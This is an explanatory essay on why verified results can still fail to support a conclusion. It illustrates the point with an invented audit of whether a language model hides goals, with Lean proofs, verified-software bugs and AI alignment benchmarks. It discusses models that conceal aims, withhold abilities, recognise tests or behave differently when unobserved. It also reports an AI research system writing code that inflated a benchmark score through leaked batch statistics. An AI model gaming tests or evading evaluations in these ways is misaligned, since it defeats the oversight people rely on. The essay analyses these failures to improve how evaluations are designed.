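# Checking research results and checking the conclusions drawn from them

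## What a checked result does and does not establish

Researchers usually publish a set of results, such as scores, measurements, lines of a proof or tests that a program passed, along with a claim, a general statement that they ask readers to believe because of those results. Readers have well-established ways of checking results, such as rerunning the experiment, recomputing the statistics or following the proof line by line. To check the claim, they must also judge whether the results, even if they are all correct, give good enough reason to believe it. Logicians have studied that judgement since at least the nineteenth century. It has become a practical matter in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because conclusions about whether a system is safe often rest on many separate tests.

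### Ten experiments and one claim

In this invented example, a company claims that its language model, which can write text and operate software, does not pursue hidden goals. A hidden goal is an aim that the model works towards while concealing it from the people in charge. To support this claim, the company reports ten experiments and publishes the code, prompts and logs so that an outside reviewer can rerun every experiment.

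| Experiment and result | What a reviewer can check | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Asked about its aims in 2,000 prompts, the model named none beyond its assigned task | Rerun the prompts, read the answers | Whether a model with a hidden goal would admit to it |
| 2. Under pressure to state falsehoods, the model lied in 1% of cases | Rerun the test, recount | Whether honesty about facts extends to its own aims |
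| 3. In 500 simulated office jobs, the model never used an administrator password it came across | Rerun the jobs, search the logs | Whether the model took the simulation for real work |
| 4. The model behaved the same when told that nobody was recording it | Compare the two sets of logs | Whether it believed this |
| 5. A search of 10,000 samples of its written reasoning turned up no plan against a user | Repeat the search, read a sample | Whether the written reasoning matches what drives its actions |
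| 6. A detector of internal signs of deception, built using a deliberately deceptive model, raised no alarm | Rerun the detector on both models | Whether deception would look the same inside this model |
| 7. Five specialists spent 200 hours trying to provoke covert behaviour and failed | Read the transcripts, retry the prompts | Whether other provocations would work |
| 8. Auditors found no planted flaw in 300 programs that the model wrote | Audit the programs again | Whether the auditors would recognise a well-made one |
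| 9. Extra training did not raise its scores on difficult tasks | Repeat the training, rescore | Whether that training would expose an ability the model was withholding |
| 10. In 30 days at a mock company, the model took no unauthorised action | Replay the logs | Whether a hidden goal would call for action in that time and place |

Suppose the reviewer confirms all ten. Each confirmation is a local check, meaning that it covers one result or one step and the reviewer can make it without judging the claim as a whole.

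The third experiment's result, meaning what it directly establishes, is that the model left the password alone in 500 simulated jobs. The company wants to claim that the model does not grab access when it has the chance. Moving from what was measured to a claim about the world is an interpretive step, and it is a leap if the evidence does not support it. Here the step depends on the model having treated the simulation as real. If none of the ten reports mentions that condition, it is an unstated assumption, which is something the claim depends on that appears nowhere among the items offered for checking. The conclusions drawn from the eighth and tenth experiments may well depend on it too.

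The right-hand column is still incomplete because it treats each experiment separately. Nobody has checked whether the ten experiments together cover the ways a hidden goal could show itself. The company could respond with an eleventh experiment, testing whether the model can tell simulated jobs from real ones. That experiment would be well worth running, but somebody would have to interpret its result too.

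### The statement that is not on the list

Call the ten results P1 to P10 and the claim C. A reviewer who verifies all ten has verified the conjunction "P1 and P2 and ... and P10". To get from there to C, the reviewer also needs

S: "P1 and P2 and ... and P10 together support C."

Each result describes one experiment, while the conclusion drawn from the results describes how all of them bear on the claim. The conclusion can therefore be false even when every result is true, no matter how many results there are.

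Experiments can support a conclusion to different degrees. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that before seeing any test results the reviewer puts the chance of a hidden goal at 10%, and that a model without one is certain to pass all ten tests. If a model with a hidden goal has a 1% chance of passing all ten, Bayes' rule lowers the 10% to 0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9), or about 0.1%. If it has a 90% chance, the figure is 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9), or about 9%. The ten verified results are the same in both cases. The figures differ because of how often a model with a hidden goal would pass, which the reviewer can't learn by rerunning the tests on this model.

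In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin imagined somebody defending an assertion against a challenger. The challenger first asks "What have you got to go on?", and the defender answers with facts, which Toulmin called data. A challenger who accepts the data can still ask "How do you get there?" More facts can't answer this question, because it arises about them too. The defender has to give a general rule that permits the step from data of this kind to a claim of this kind. Toulmin called such a rule a warrant and built his account of argument around it.

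Toulmin's stock example is Harry, who was born in Bermuda (datum) and is therefore a British subject (claim), on the warrant that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. The philosopher David Hitchcock explains in *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) that the warrant has exceptions, which Toulmin called rebuttals, for instance if neither of Harry's parents is British. The warrant also needs its own justification, called its backing, which for Harry is the British Nationality Acts.

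In the invented case, the ten results are the data, and the warrant would be roughly "if a model passes tests of this kind, we may assume it pursues no hidden goals". An obvious rebuttal is "unless the model can recognise the tests". For backing, the company could give the same tests to models that engineers had trained to have a hidden goal, and report how many the tests caught. Only the sixth of the ten experiments involves such a model.

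Hitchcock stresses that warrants are general, so the rule about Harry also covers Jane, Sarah and everyone else born in Bermuda. A reviewer can therefore test the rule behind the ten experiments on other models. If even one model with a known hidden goal passed all ten tests, the company would have to explain why the rule should still be trusted for its own model.

He also denies that an argument has just one warrant. Several rules, some wider and some narrower, could license the same step, and it is more useful to ask whether any of them is established. Hitchcock reports van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger's objection that data and warrants can't be told apart in practice. He tried to tell them apart in 50 arguments drawn at random from books in a university library and had difficulty with one. This is decent evidence, though he was defending the distinction and judging his own success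 in applying it. A later chapter, *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant*, argues instead that it is a mistake to pick out any statement in an argument's text as its warrant. If so, a reviewer has even less reason to expect the warrant among the listed items.

In some arguments, there is no gap between the checked result and the conclusion. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) explain in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Toulmin that he called an argument "analytic" when checking the backing involves checking the claim itself, and that he thought such arguments rare. The company could get close to one by claiming less. If it said only "this model passed these ten tests", the reviewer's ten local checks would cover the whole claim.

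### Why writing the inference down does not settle it

Adding S to the list is a natural repair, but it only makes the argument look complete. The company's eleventh item would be "if P1 to P10 are true, this model pursues no hidden goals". In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, Lewis Carroll showed why the extra item is not enough.

Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

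- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true", and it does. The Tortoise then points out that a person might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z, unless they also granted (D) "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true". Achilles writes that down too, and then an (E). Some months later he is still writing, and the Tortoise puts the count at a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

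Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that the dialogue drew no published reply in Carroll's lifetime and that philosophers of logic now consider it a classic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual moral, that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. People use rules to reason, and if they turn a rule into another premise, they need another rule to use that premise. Hitchcock similarly insists that a warrant is a rule for drawing conclusions, not a hidden premise.

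Writing S down is still useful despite the regress. Carroll's conditional C is beyond reasonable doubt, so the Tortoise is merely being stubborn. The company's eleventh item, by contrast, is a substantive claim about AI systems that may well be false, and writing it out lets a reviewer attack it. But it appears on the same list as ten items that the reviewer can confirm by rerunning something, even though the reviewer can't confirm this one that way.

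### Reproducible, true and sound

People sometimes say a study "holds up" without specifying which of three properties they mean. A result is reproducible if others get it again when they repeat the work. A conclusion is true if it describes the world accurately. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its reasoning supports its conclusion.

If a configuration error had disabled the administrator password, no model could have used it, and every laboratory that reran the 500 jobs would see it go unused. The result would be reproducible, but the argument from it to the conclusion that the model has no hidden goals would be unsound, because the test would have come out the same for any model. The conclusion would still be true if the model had no hidden goals, but the same test on a second model that did have one would give the same reproducible result and lead to a false conclusion.

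Soundness can also occur without reproducibility. If a trustworthy log records the model telling one deliberate lie, the conclusion "this model is capable of lying" is well supported, even if nobody can get it to lie again. And since experimental support is rarely conclusive, a sound argument in this broad sense can now and then have a false conclusion. (A sound deductive argument cannot.)

For safety work, soundness is the most important property, because a company that was right about its first model by luck will use the same tests on the next one.

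### Research that arrives faster than reviewers can read it

AI has made results much easier to produce. In September 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026). Between 150 and 300 volunteers screen them for basic quality only, or roughly 135 to 270 papers each that month. arXiv has since limited each submitter to two papers a month. Xataka blames AI for the volume, though a count of submissions cannot show how much of the growth is due to it. Checking has become easier too, but Saunders (2026) observes in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* that this has happened mostly where a machine can test a claim against something definite, which is usually possible for local checks but rarely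 for interpretive steps.

The same pressure is reaching alignment research, which tries to make AI systems' goals and behaviour match what people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to reduce ten measurable failures in language models, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's opinion). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method and trying it for about half an hour. The best method for each failure was chosen from roughly 150. The researchers say this is far more than a person could inspect by rerunning, so they made each agent describe its method in a short paper before seeing any scores, and used AI monitors to compare the paper with the code.

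On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. A better score on a deception benchmark does not by itself establish that the model has become honest. The unseen benchmark and some open-ended conversational audits test part of that inference.

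Some researchers want to go much further. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes and criticises their plan. Under the plan, developers first build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help produce evidence that the next, more capable generation is not scheming either. Each generation does the same for the next, and people hand over more of the research each time. Every round ends in an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how probable it is that the next system is safe. The company's claim about hidden goals is a smaller assessment of the same kind.

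The case for automating alignment research is mostly about time. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that making very capable AI safe could take an enormous amount of work, that it may have to happen fast, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, because science has a good record of judging such work. He is less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, which evaluators mostly have to judge by thinking it over. He hopes that automating the experimental part will produce better ways of evaluating the rest.

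Bowkis and colleagues similarly distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. In the invented example, rerunning the ten experiments is crisp and judging S is fuzzy. They argue that correct results can still add up to a wrong safety assessment, and that a large volume of AI-generated work will pressure reviewers to hurry. They disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how reassuring the history of science should be. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, and later experiments and theory corrected the error. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

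## Proofs and code: where checking every step suffices, and where it stops

Formal proof is the clearest case in which checking every part is enough to check the claim. A formal proof is a list of lines in a precisely defined language. Each line is either an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or a statement that follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of inference rules. If the lines a rule starts from are true, so is the line it produces. Suppose the axioms are true. Line 1 must be an axiom, so it is true. Line 2 is either an axiom or follows from line 1, so it is true as well. The same reasoning applies to every later line, including the last, which is the theorem.

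In a formal proof, every line comes with its connection to earlier lines, so a reviewer who has checked the lines has checked the connections too. The ten experiments on the company's model lack this structure, so somebody has to make a separate judgement, S, to connect them to the claim. The rules of a formal proof also preserve truth always, not just usually, which matters when an argument is long. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

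### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a widely used proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. It treats a proof as an object, and a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. In Carroll's triangle example, a proof of A (things equal to the same thing are equal to each other) is a function that takes a proof of B and returns a proof of Z. Lean applies the function without needing a further premise C to justify the step, so there is no regress.

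People and AI systems rarely write these proofs out in full. They write short commands, such as "argue by induction on n", which Lean expands into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof step by step. Since the kernel checks only the finished proof, it doesn't matter where the idea came from or whether the software that expanded the commands has bugs. When a step is wrong, the check fails at a specific place, whereas a long prose argument can contain a flaw that nobody finds.

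Anyone who relies on a Lean proof still trusts the axioms, the kernel, the definitions and the match between the Lean statement and the intended one.

The axioms and the kernel are fairly reliable. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, hosted by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. A solution counts only if the kernel accepts the proof and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof, and a shortcut that trusts compiled code instead of the kernel. Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's developers have fixed at least one that was exploitable. A solver could also tamper with the proof's environment, for instance by changing what a symbol means, so that the kernel accepts a proof of a different statement. Separate tools check for such tampering.

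Definitions are riskier. One in the collection was intended to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and its first version required every coefficient to be odd. But Lean gives each polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are all zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Anyone could therefore have proved that all such polynomials have any given property, and the kernel would have correctly accepted the proof.

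### Erdős problem 124

Whether a formal statement matches the intended one came under public scrutiny in November 2025. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes worded them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of problem 124, which had been open for about 30 years.

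The problem it solved starts with several different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers, listed in order and starting from 1 for each number, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The problem is to determine whether, for every such set of numbers, every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from the set's list of powers, with no entry used twice.

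It is. By a known result called Brown's criterion, a list that starts with 1 yields every positive whole number in this way if no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. For any entry x and any chosen number d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding over all the chosen numbers gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So every entry meets the condition.

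Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper, in which the list omits the 1s and perhaps other small powers. The short argument fails at the first entry of that list. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, attributed the difference to Erdős having left out a key hypothesis when he restated the problem.

Mathematicians caught this within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Nguyễn started in 2025, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Bloom then explained that the proof was correct but settled only the easier of two versions of the problem, and that it appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He rated the solved version as hard as a competition problem.

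The Lean statement was also flawed because it initially included an unintended hypothesis, though *Formal Conjectures* notes that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, said he believed the formal version was faithful to the conjecture on the website. He could well be right, but the website's wording came from Erdős, who may have written down the wrong problem in 1997. Bloom calls that pure speculation and points out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors missed it. If they did miss it, Erdős might have meant the easy version after all, and checking the Lean statement more carefully could not settle which version he meant.

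### How often the statement is wrong

By the time of the 2026 paper, contributors to the Formal Conjectures collection had fixed 291 misformalisations, formal statements that differ in meaning from the intended statement.

| Source of the error | Cases fixed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside a limit |
| The behaviour of Lean's built-in objects | 103 | The polynomials with odd coefficients |
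| Misrepresentation of the source | 140 | The formaliser left out a hypothesis |
| A convention the source took for granted | 23 | The question was meant only for large numbers |
| A copying error in the literature | 15 | "At most" became "exactly" |
| A mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

In 252 of these cases the informal statement was fine and the error came from translating it. But the table covers only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. A separate audit of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than the intended claim, an error that lets a solver get credit for proving more than it did. This is fairly reassuring, though 50 of the 100 were simple supporting statements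 and none was an open problem.

The results are much worse for the problems that AI systems actually solve. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. The agent wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and human graders reached a firm verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had in mind, so about four in five of the technically correct answers solved the wrong problem.

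Most of these failures came from ambiguous terms. The researchers had not given the agent the conventions set out on Bloom's site, and it often picked a different, equally legitimate meaning. Other cases were harder to spot. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied the wording from one of Erdős's papers, but that wording was flawed, and the team learned this only after consulting outside experts. The team says that checking whether solutions were already in the literature and addressed the intended problem took longer than any other step.

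The 14% and the four in five measure different things, because the first concerns translations into Lean and the second an agent's reading of English. Still, we should expect some gap like this, because a misstatement often makes a problem easy. A system that tries hundreds of problems and reports the ones it solved will therefore report a disproportionate number of misstated ones. John Baez mentions another misstated problem, number 480, for which Aristotle found a trivial proof because of an error in the formalisation.

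Erdős Problem 728 has a trivial solution as originally worded. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must exceed a certain fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a multiple of log n. This wording allows a = b = n, with n large, which makes both products n!·n!, so one divides the other. The repaired version rules this out by also limiting how far a + b may exceed n. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) translated an AI system's Lean proof into ordinary mathematics and calls the problem the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI working autonomously.

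A proof attempt can be useful even when it doesn't solve the intended problem. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove every statement in the Google DeepMind collection, and when they succeed, people usually find that the statement was faulty. Some of the corrections have gone back to Bloom, who has changed the wording on his site.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

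If a Lean proof passes the kernel and uses no illegitimate axioms, then the Lean statement is a theorem. This spares referees a great deal of work, but they still have to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem announced in the manuscript, and judge whether the result is new and important. They also can't assume that the prose proof is correct, since it may differ from the formal one.

Readers depend on ordinary refereeing for the remaining 58% or so. OpenAI has acknowledged that some unformalised results could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.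 Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but it would accept one with a wrong hypothesis if somebody had copied that hypothesis into the formal statement. It doesn't check citations.

Expert review has barely begun. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI set up the panel, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article in which Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who gave up on the manuscript about a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once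 as a journal referee. This is one person's reaction to one paper, and it doesn't show that the proof is wrong, but a Lean proof is especially important when specialists can't follow the paper.

OpenAI had set itself a higher standard in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formalisations, and each of the ten results came with a Lean proof, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. Formalisation has not kept pace with the writing of the 722 manuscripts.

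Readers can at least ask for a plain account of what each formal proof covers. An entry on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, is a good model. It concerns a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The entry lists the three standard axioms and confirms that the proof uses no others. It also warns that the theorem is weaker than a related one that requires the number of pairs to grow by a fixed extra power of n, a limitation that readers could not see from the list of axioms alone.

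### Bugs around verified software

Programmers use the same methods to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program should do and the conditions under which it will run. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how well such proofs work in practice for distributed systems, which run on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another and are notoriously difficult to program. The researchers looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and testing it.

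Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in formally verified distributed systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the verified procedures by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Developers had confirmed 12 protocol bugs in four widely used unverified systems within a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Even so, the results are decent evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

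Most of the shim bugs came from a false assumption. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose messages or deliver them twice. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. The developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee held as long as the network behaved as the proof assumed, but users could still get inconsistent data.

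In IronFleet, the gap was in the specification. The server had code to prevent it from carrying out the same request twice, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers did not consider the omission a bug, since in their view it was outside the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

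Two of the tool bugs were serious because they occurred together. IronFleet's package included incompatible library files, which made the theorem prover crash on startup. A developer would normally notice the crash, but the program that read the prover's output stopped at the first message and never reached the one reporting the crash. As a result, the tool reported every program as correct, even one that asserted a false statement.

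These were three research prototypes from almost a decade ago, so the proportions may not carry over to other systems. The general problem has persisted, at least in the view of the testing company Antithesis, which writes about the coordination protocol Raft that running code is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions, even when the design has a formal proof. (Antithesis sells a way of finding such bugs.)

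### Combining guarantees

Chapar's proof established a conditional guarantee, and computer scientists have a rule for combining such guarantees. Let M1 and M2 be two components, A an assumption, and G the property that users want.

- M1 guarantees G whenever A holds.
- M2 guarantees A.
- Therefore M1 and M2 together guarantee G.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning. It lets one reviewer check M1 without looking inside M2 and another do the reverse, and their combined results establish a property of the whole system. In Chapar, M1 was the verified server, G was consistent data and A was reliable delivery. M2 was the code that sent messages over UDP. The reasoning about M1 was fine, but the second premise was false because M2 did not guarantee A.

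The rule also requires that the two components influence each other only in ways that A covers. If M2 can overwrite M1's memory, G can fail even when delivery is reliable.

Circular assumptions need more care. If M1 guarantees G when A holds, and M2 guarantees A when G holds, A and G may still both be false. For example, suppose two programs each display a number and keep copying the other's. M1 shows 1 if M2 does, and M2 shows 1 if M1 does. If both start at 0, both guarantees are met, but both programs show 0 forever.

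Adding time can fix the argument. Suppose both programs show 1 at the first step, and each is guaranteed to show 1 at any later step if the other showed 1 at the step before. Then both show 1 at step 2, at step 3, and so on. The argument is no longer circular because each program relies only on what the other has already done. This works for guarantees that something bad will never happen, but not for guarantees that something good will eventually happen. If each program is guaranteed to act only once the other has acted, both can meet their guarantees without ever acting.

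### Two changes that pass their tests

Programmers usually don't state what their code changes assume. In this invented example, two programmers are improving software that scores an image classifier. The test set has five pictures, and the third is a duplicate of the first.

The first programmer changes the code to remove duplicate pictures. Her tests confirm that no duplicates remain and that no other picture was removed. To make scoring faster, the second programmer changes the code to read the labels from the original file once and store them by position. His tests use a small set without duplicates and confirm that each picture gets the right label. Both changes pass their tests, and because they affect different files, the version-control software combines them without a warning.

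| Position | Picture after removing duplicates | Correct label | Stored label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Picture 1 | cat | cat |
| 2 | Picture 2 | dog | dog |
| 3 | Picture 4 | bird | cat |
| 4 | Picture 5 | dog | bird |

Removing the third picture moved the later ones up, but the stored labels didn't move. A perfect classifier would now score 50%. Programmers call this a semantic merge conflict, which occurs when two changes combine cleanly as text but behave wrongly together. Rerunning both sets of tests on the combined program wouldn't reveal it, because her tests don't check labels and his test set has no duplicates to remove.

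In assume-guarantee terms, the second change guarantees correct labels if the pictures keep their original positions, but nobody guaranteed that they would or wrote that assumption down. If he had stored each label under the picture's name instead of its position, the changes would have worked together. One test that ran the combined program on a set with a duplicate and compared the labels would have caught the error, but neither programmer had a reason to think of it.

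Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues more broadly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can establish it by examining components one at a time. Whether a valve is safe, for example, depends on the plant around it. She discusses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the sensors in its legs gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, and the software then shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson argues that the components did what their designers had specified and that the accident came from how they interacted.

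Assume-guarantee reasoning would have exposed the problem if somebody had written down the software's assumption that a touchdown signal means the craft is on the ground, since the legs violated it. Leveson's argument is strongest when nobody has written the assumption down, so she recommends starting from the accidents to prevent and working down to what each component must not do.

### When local checks add up

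Checking the parts is enough when each step preserves truth, the parts interact only through explicit interfaces, and the specification captures what people meant. Software tests usually fail the first condition, because a passed test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

Interfaces probably take the least work to improve. The components where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs were typically only a few hundred lines of code, and a toolkit they built to test such components detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They already knew about those bugs when they designed it, so it would presumably do less well on new ones.

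Checking a specification is harder, because what people meant exists only in their heads and in loosely worded prose. Mathematicians can test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it, and more than a third of the Formal Conjectures collection consists of such supporting statements. With software, researchers can deliberately break a program and check whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program at random. With some guidance about where to look, it rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification. This took an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts, depending on the part of the program.

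Another safeguard is to write the statement before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, it used a Lean statement already in the collection, with only technical adjustments. OpenAI therefore could not fit the statement to its proof. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and the proof establishes two, both for a fluid under an external force. People can read the Lean statement and decide how much of the original question it answers.

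Experimental research can borrow some of these safeguards. The company with the ten tests could write down the assumptions behind each one, and researchers can turn some empirical claims into executable tests. But using results from 500 simulated office jobs to infer how the model behaves elsewhere is a generalisation, and no inference rule guarantees that a generalisation from true results is true.

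## The step from a measurement to its interpretation

Experimenters almost always want to conclude more than they measured. To do that, they have to assume something about how the world works, and that assumption can be wrong even if every measurement is right. Four inferences of this kind are common: from a score to the property it is meant to measure, from the tested cases to all cases, from a correlation to a cause, and from "we found none" to "there is none".

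### Four common moves

Researchers often treat a score as evidence of a property they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or honesty. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property its users say it measures. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a clear failure of construct validity in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. They built an AI system that takes a published paper, tries to improve its method and writes a new paper about the result. In one project, the method had to distinguish pictures of familiar kinds of object from pictures of unfamiliar kinds. The system often wrote code that adjusted each picture's score using statistics from its batch, the group of pictures processed together. But the standard test program puts familiar and unfamiliar pictures in separate batches, so those statistics revealed part of the answer. Rerunning the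 code would have reproduced the improved score, even though the method was no better at recognising unfamiliar objects.

Generalising from tested cases can fail even when the test is good. A model that correctly adds 500 pairs of three-digit numbers may still fail on twelve-digit numbers. If the researchers drew the pairs at random, the score is strong evidence about three-digit addition but much weaker evidence about addition in general.

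A correlation can have more than one explanation. Suppose people who switch on a chatbot's safety filter receive fewer harmful answers than people who leave it off. The filter may be working, or cautious people may both switch it on and ask milder questions. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by switching the filter on for a random half of users.

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only if it would probably have found the thing had it been there. In the invented company's third experiment, the model never used the administrator password in 500 simulated jobs. If it misused passwords in a fraction p of jobs, the chance of seeing no misuse in 500 would be (1 − p)^500. For p = 0.6% this is about 5%, so the company has decent grounds to reject rates above 0.6%, but not lower ones. A rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 misuses in a million jobs. The calculation assumes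 that the simulated jobs are a random sample of the jobs the model will do, which fails if the model can recognise a simulation.

### Alignment proxies

Alignment researchers routinely have to infer an AI system's properties from its scores, because nobody can directly measure whether its goals match what people intend. They instead measure proxies for alignment, such as performance on an honesty test.

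Suppose a model gives false answers to 1% of the questions on an honesty test, and its predecessor gave false answers to 10%. The new model may be more honest. It may also know more, and so make fewer mistakes that the test counts as lies. Or it may have learned to recognise questions that look like a test and answer those more truthfully. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need separate evidence of what the model takes to be true, and they would need to vary how test-like the questions look.

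Optimising for a proxy makes it less trustworthy. Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried many training methods and kept the one that scored best on a deception benchmark. Selecting this way favours methods that reduce deception, but also methods that raise the score in some other way. Testing the chosen method on an unseen benchmark catches it if it exploits a quirk of the first benchmark, but not if it exploits a quirk that both share, such as consisting of short, artificial questions.

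Poor construct validity is widespread across AI testing. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed several hundred published benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in how their creators defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. These weaknesses matter more for alignment than for, say, translation, because users can tell from the output that a high-scoring system translates badly but may have no comparable way to tell that one is only pretending to be honest.

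### What experts made of Kosmos's statements

One study gives separate accuracy figures for an AI system's results and its interpretations. The system, Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes reports on what it finds. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) sorted 102 statements from three of the system's reports by whether they came from a data analysis, from the literature or from interpreting the two together. Expert scientists then marked a statement "supported" if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and "refuted" if they got a different result.

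| Kind of statement | Share accurate | Counts that fit the percentages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation (synthesis) | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The gap is large and in the expected direction, but the sample is small. If there were 19 interpretive statements, as the percentages suggest, a 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. This interval is too narrow because it treats the statements as independent, and statements from the same report often depend on one another. Edison's staff led the study and themselves described the three reports as representative.

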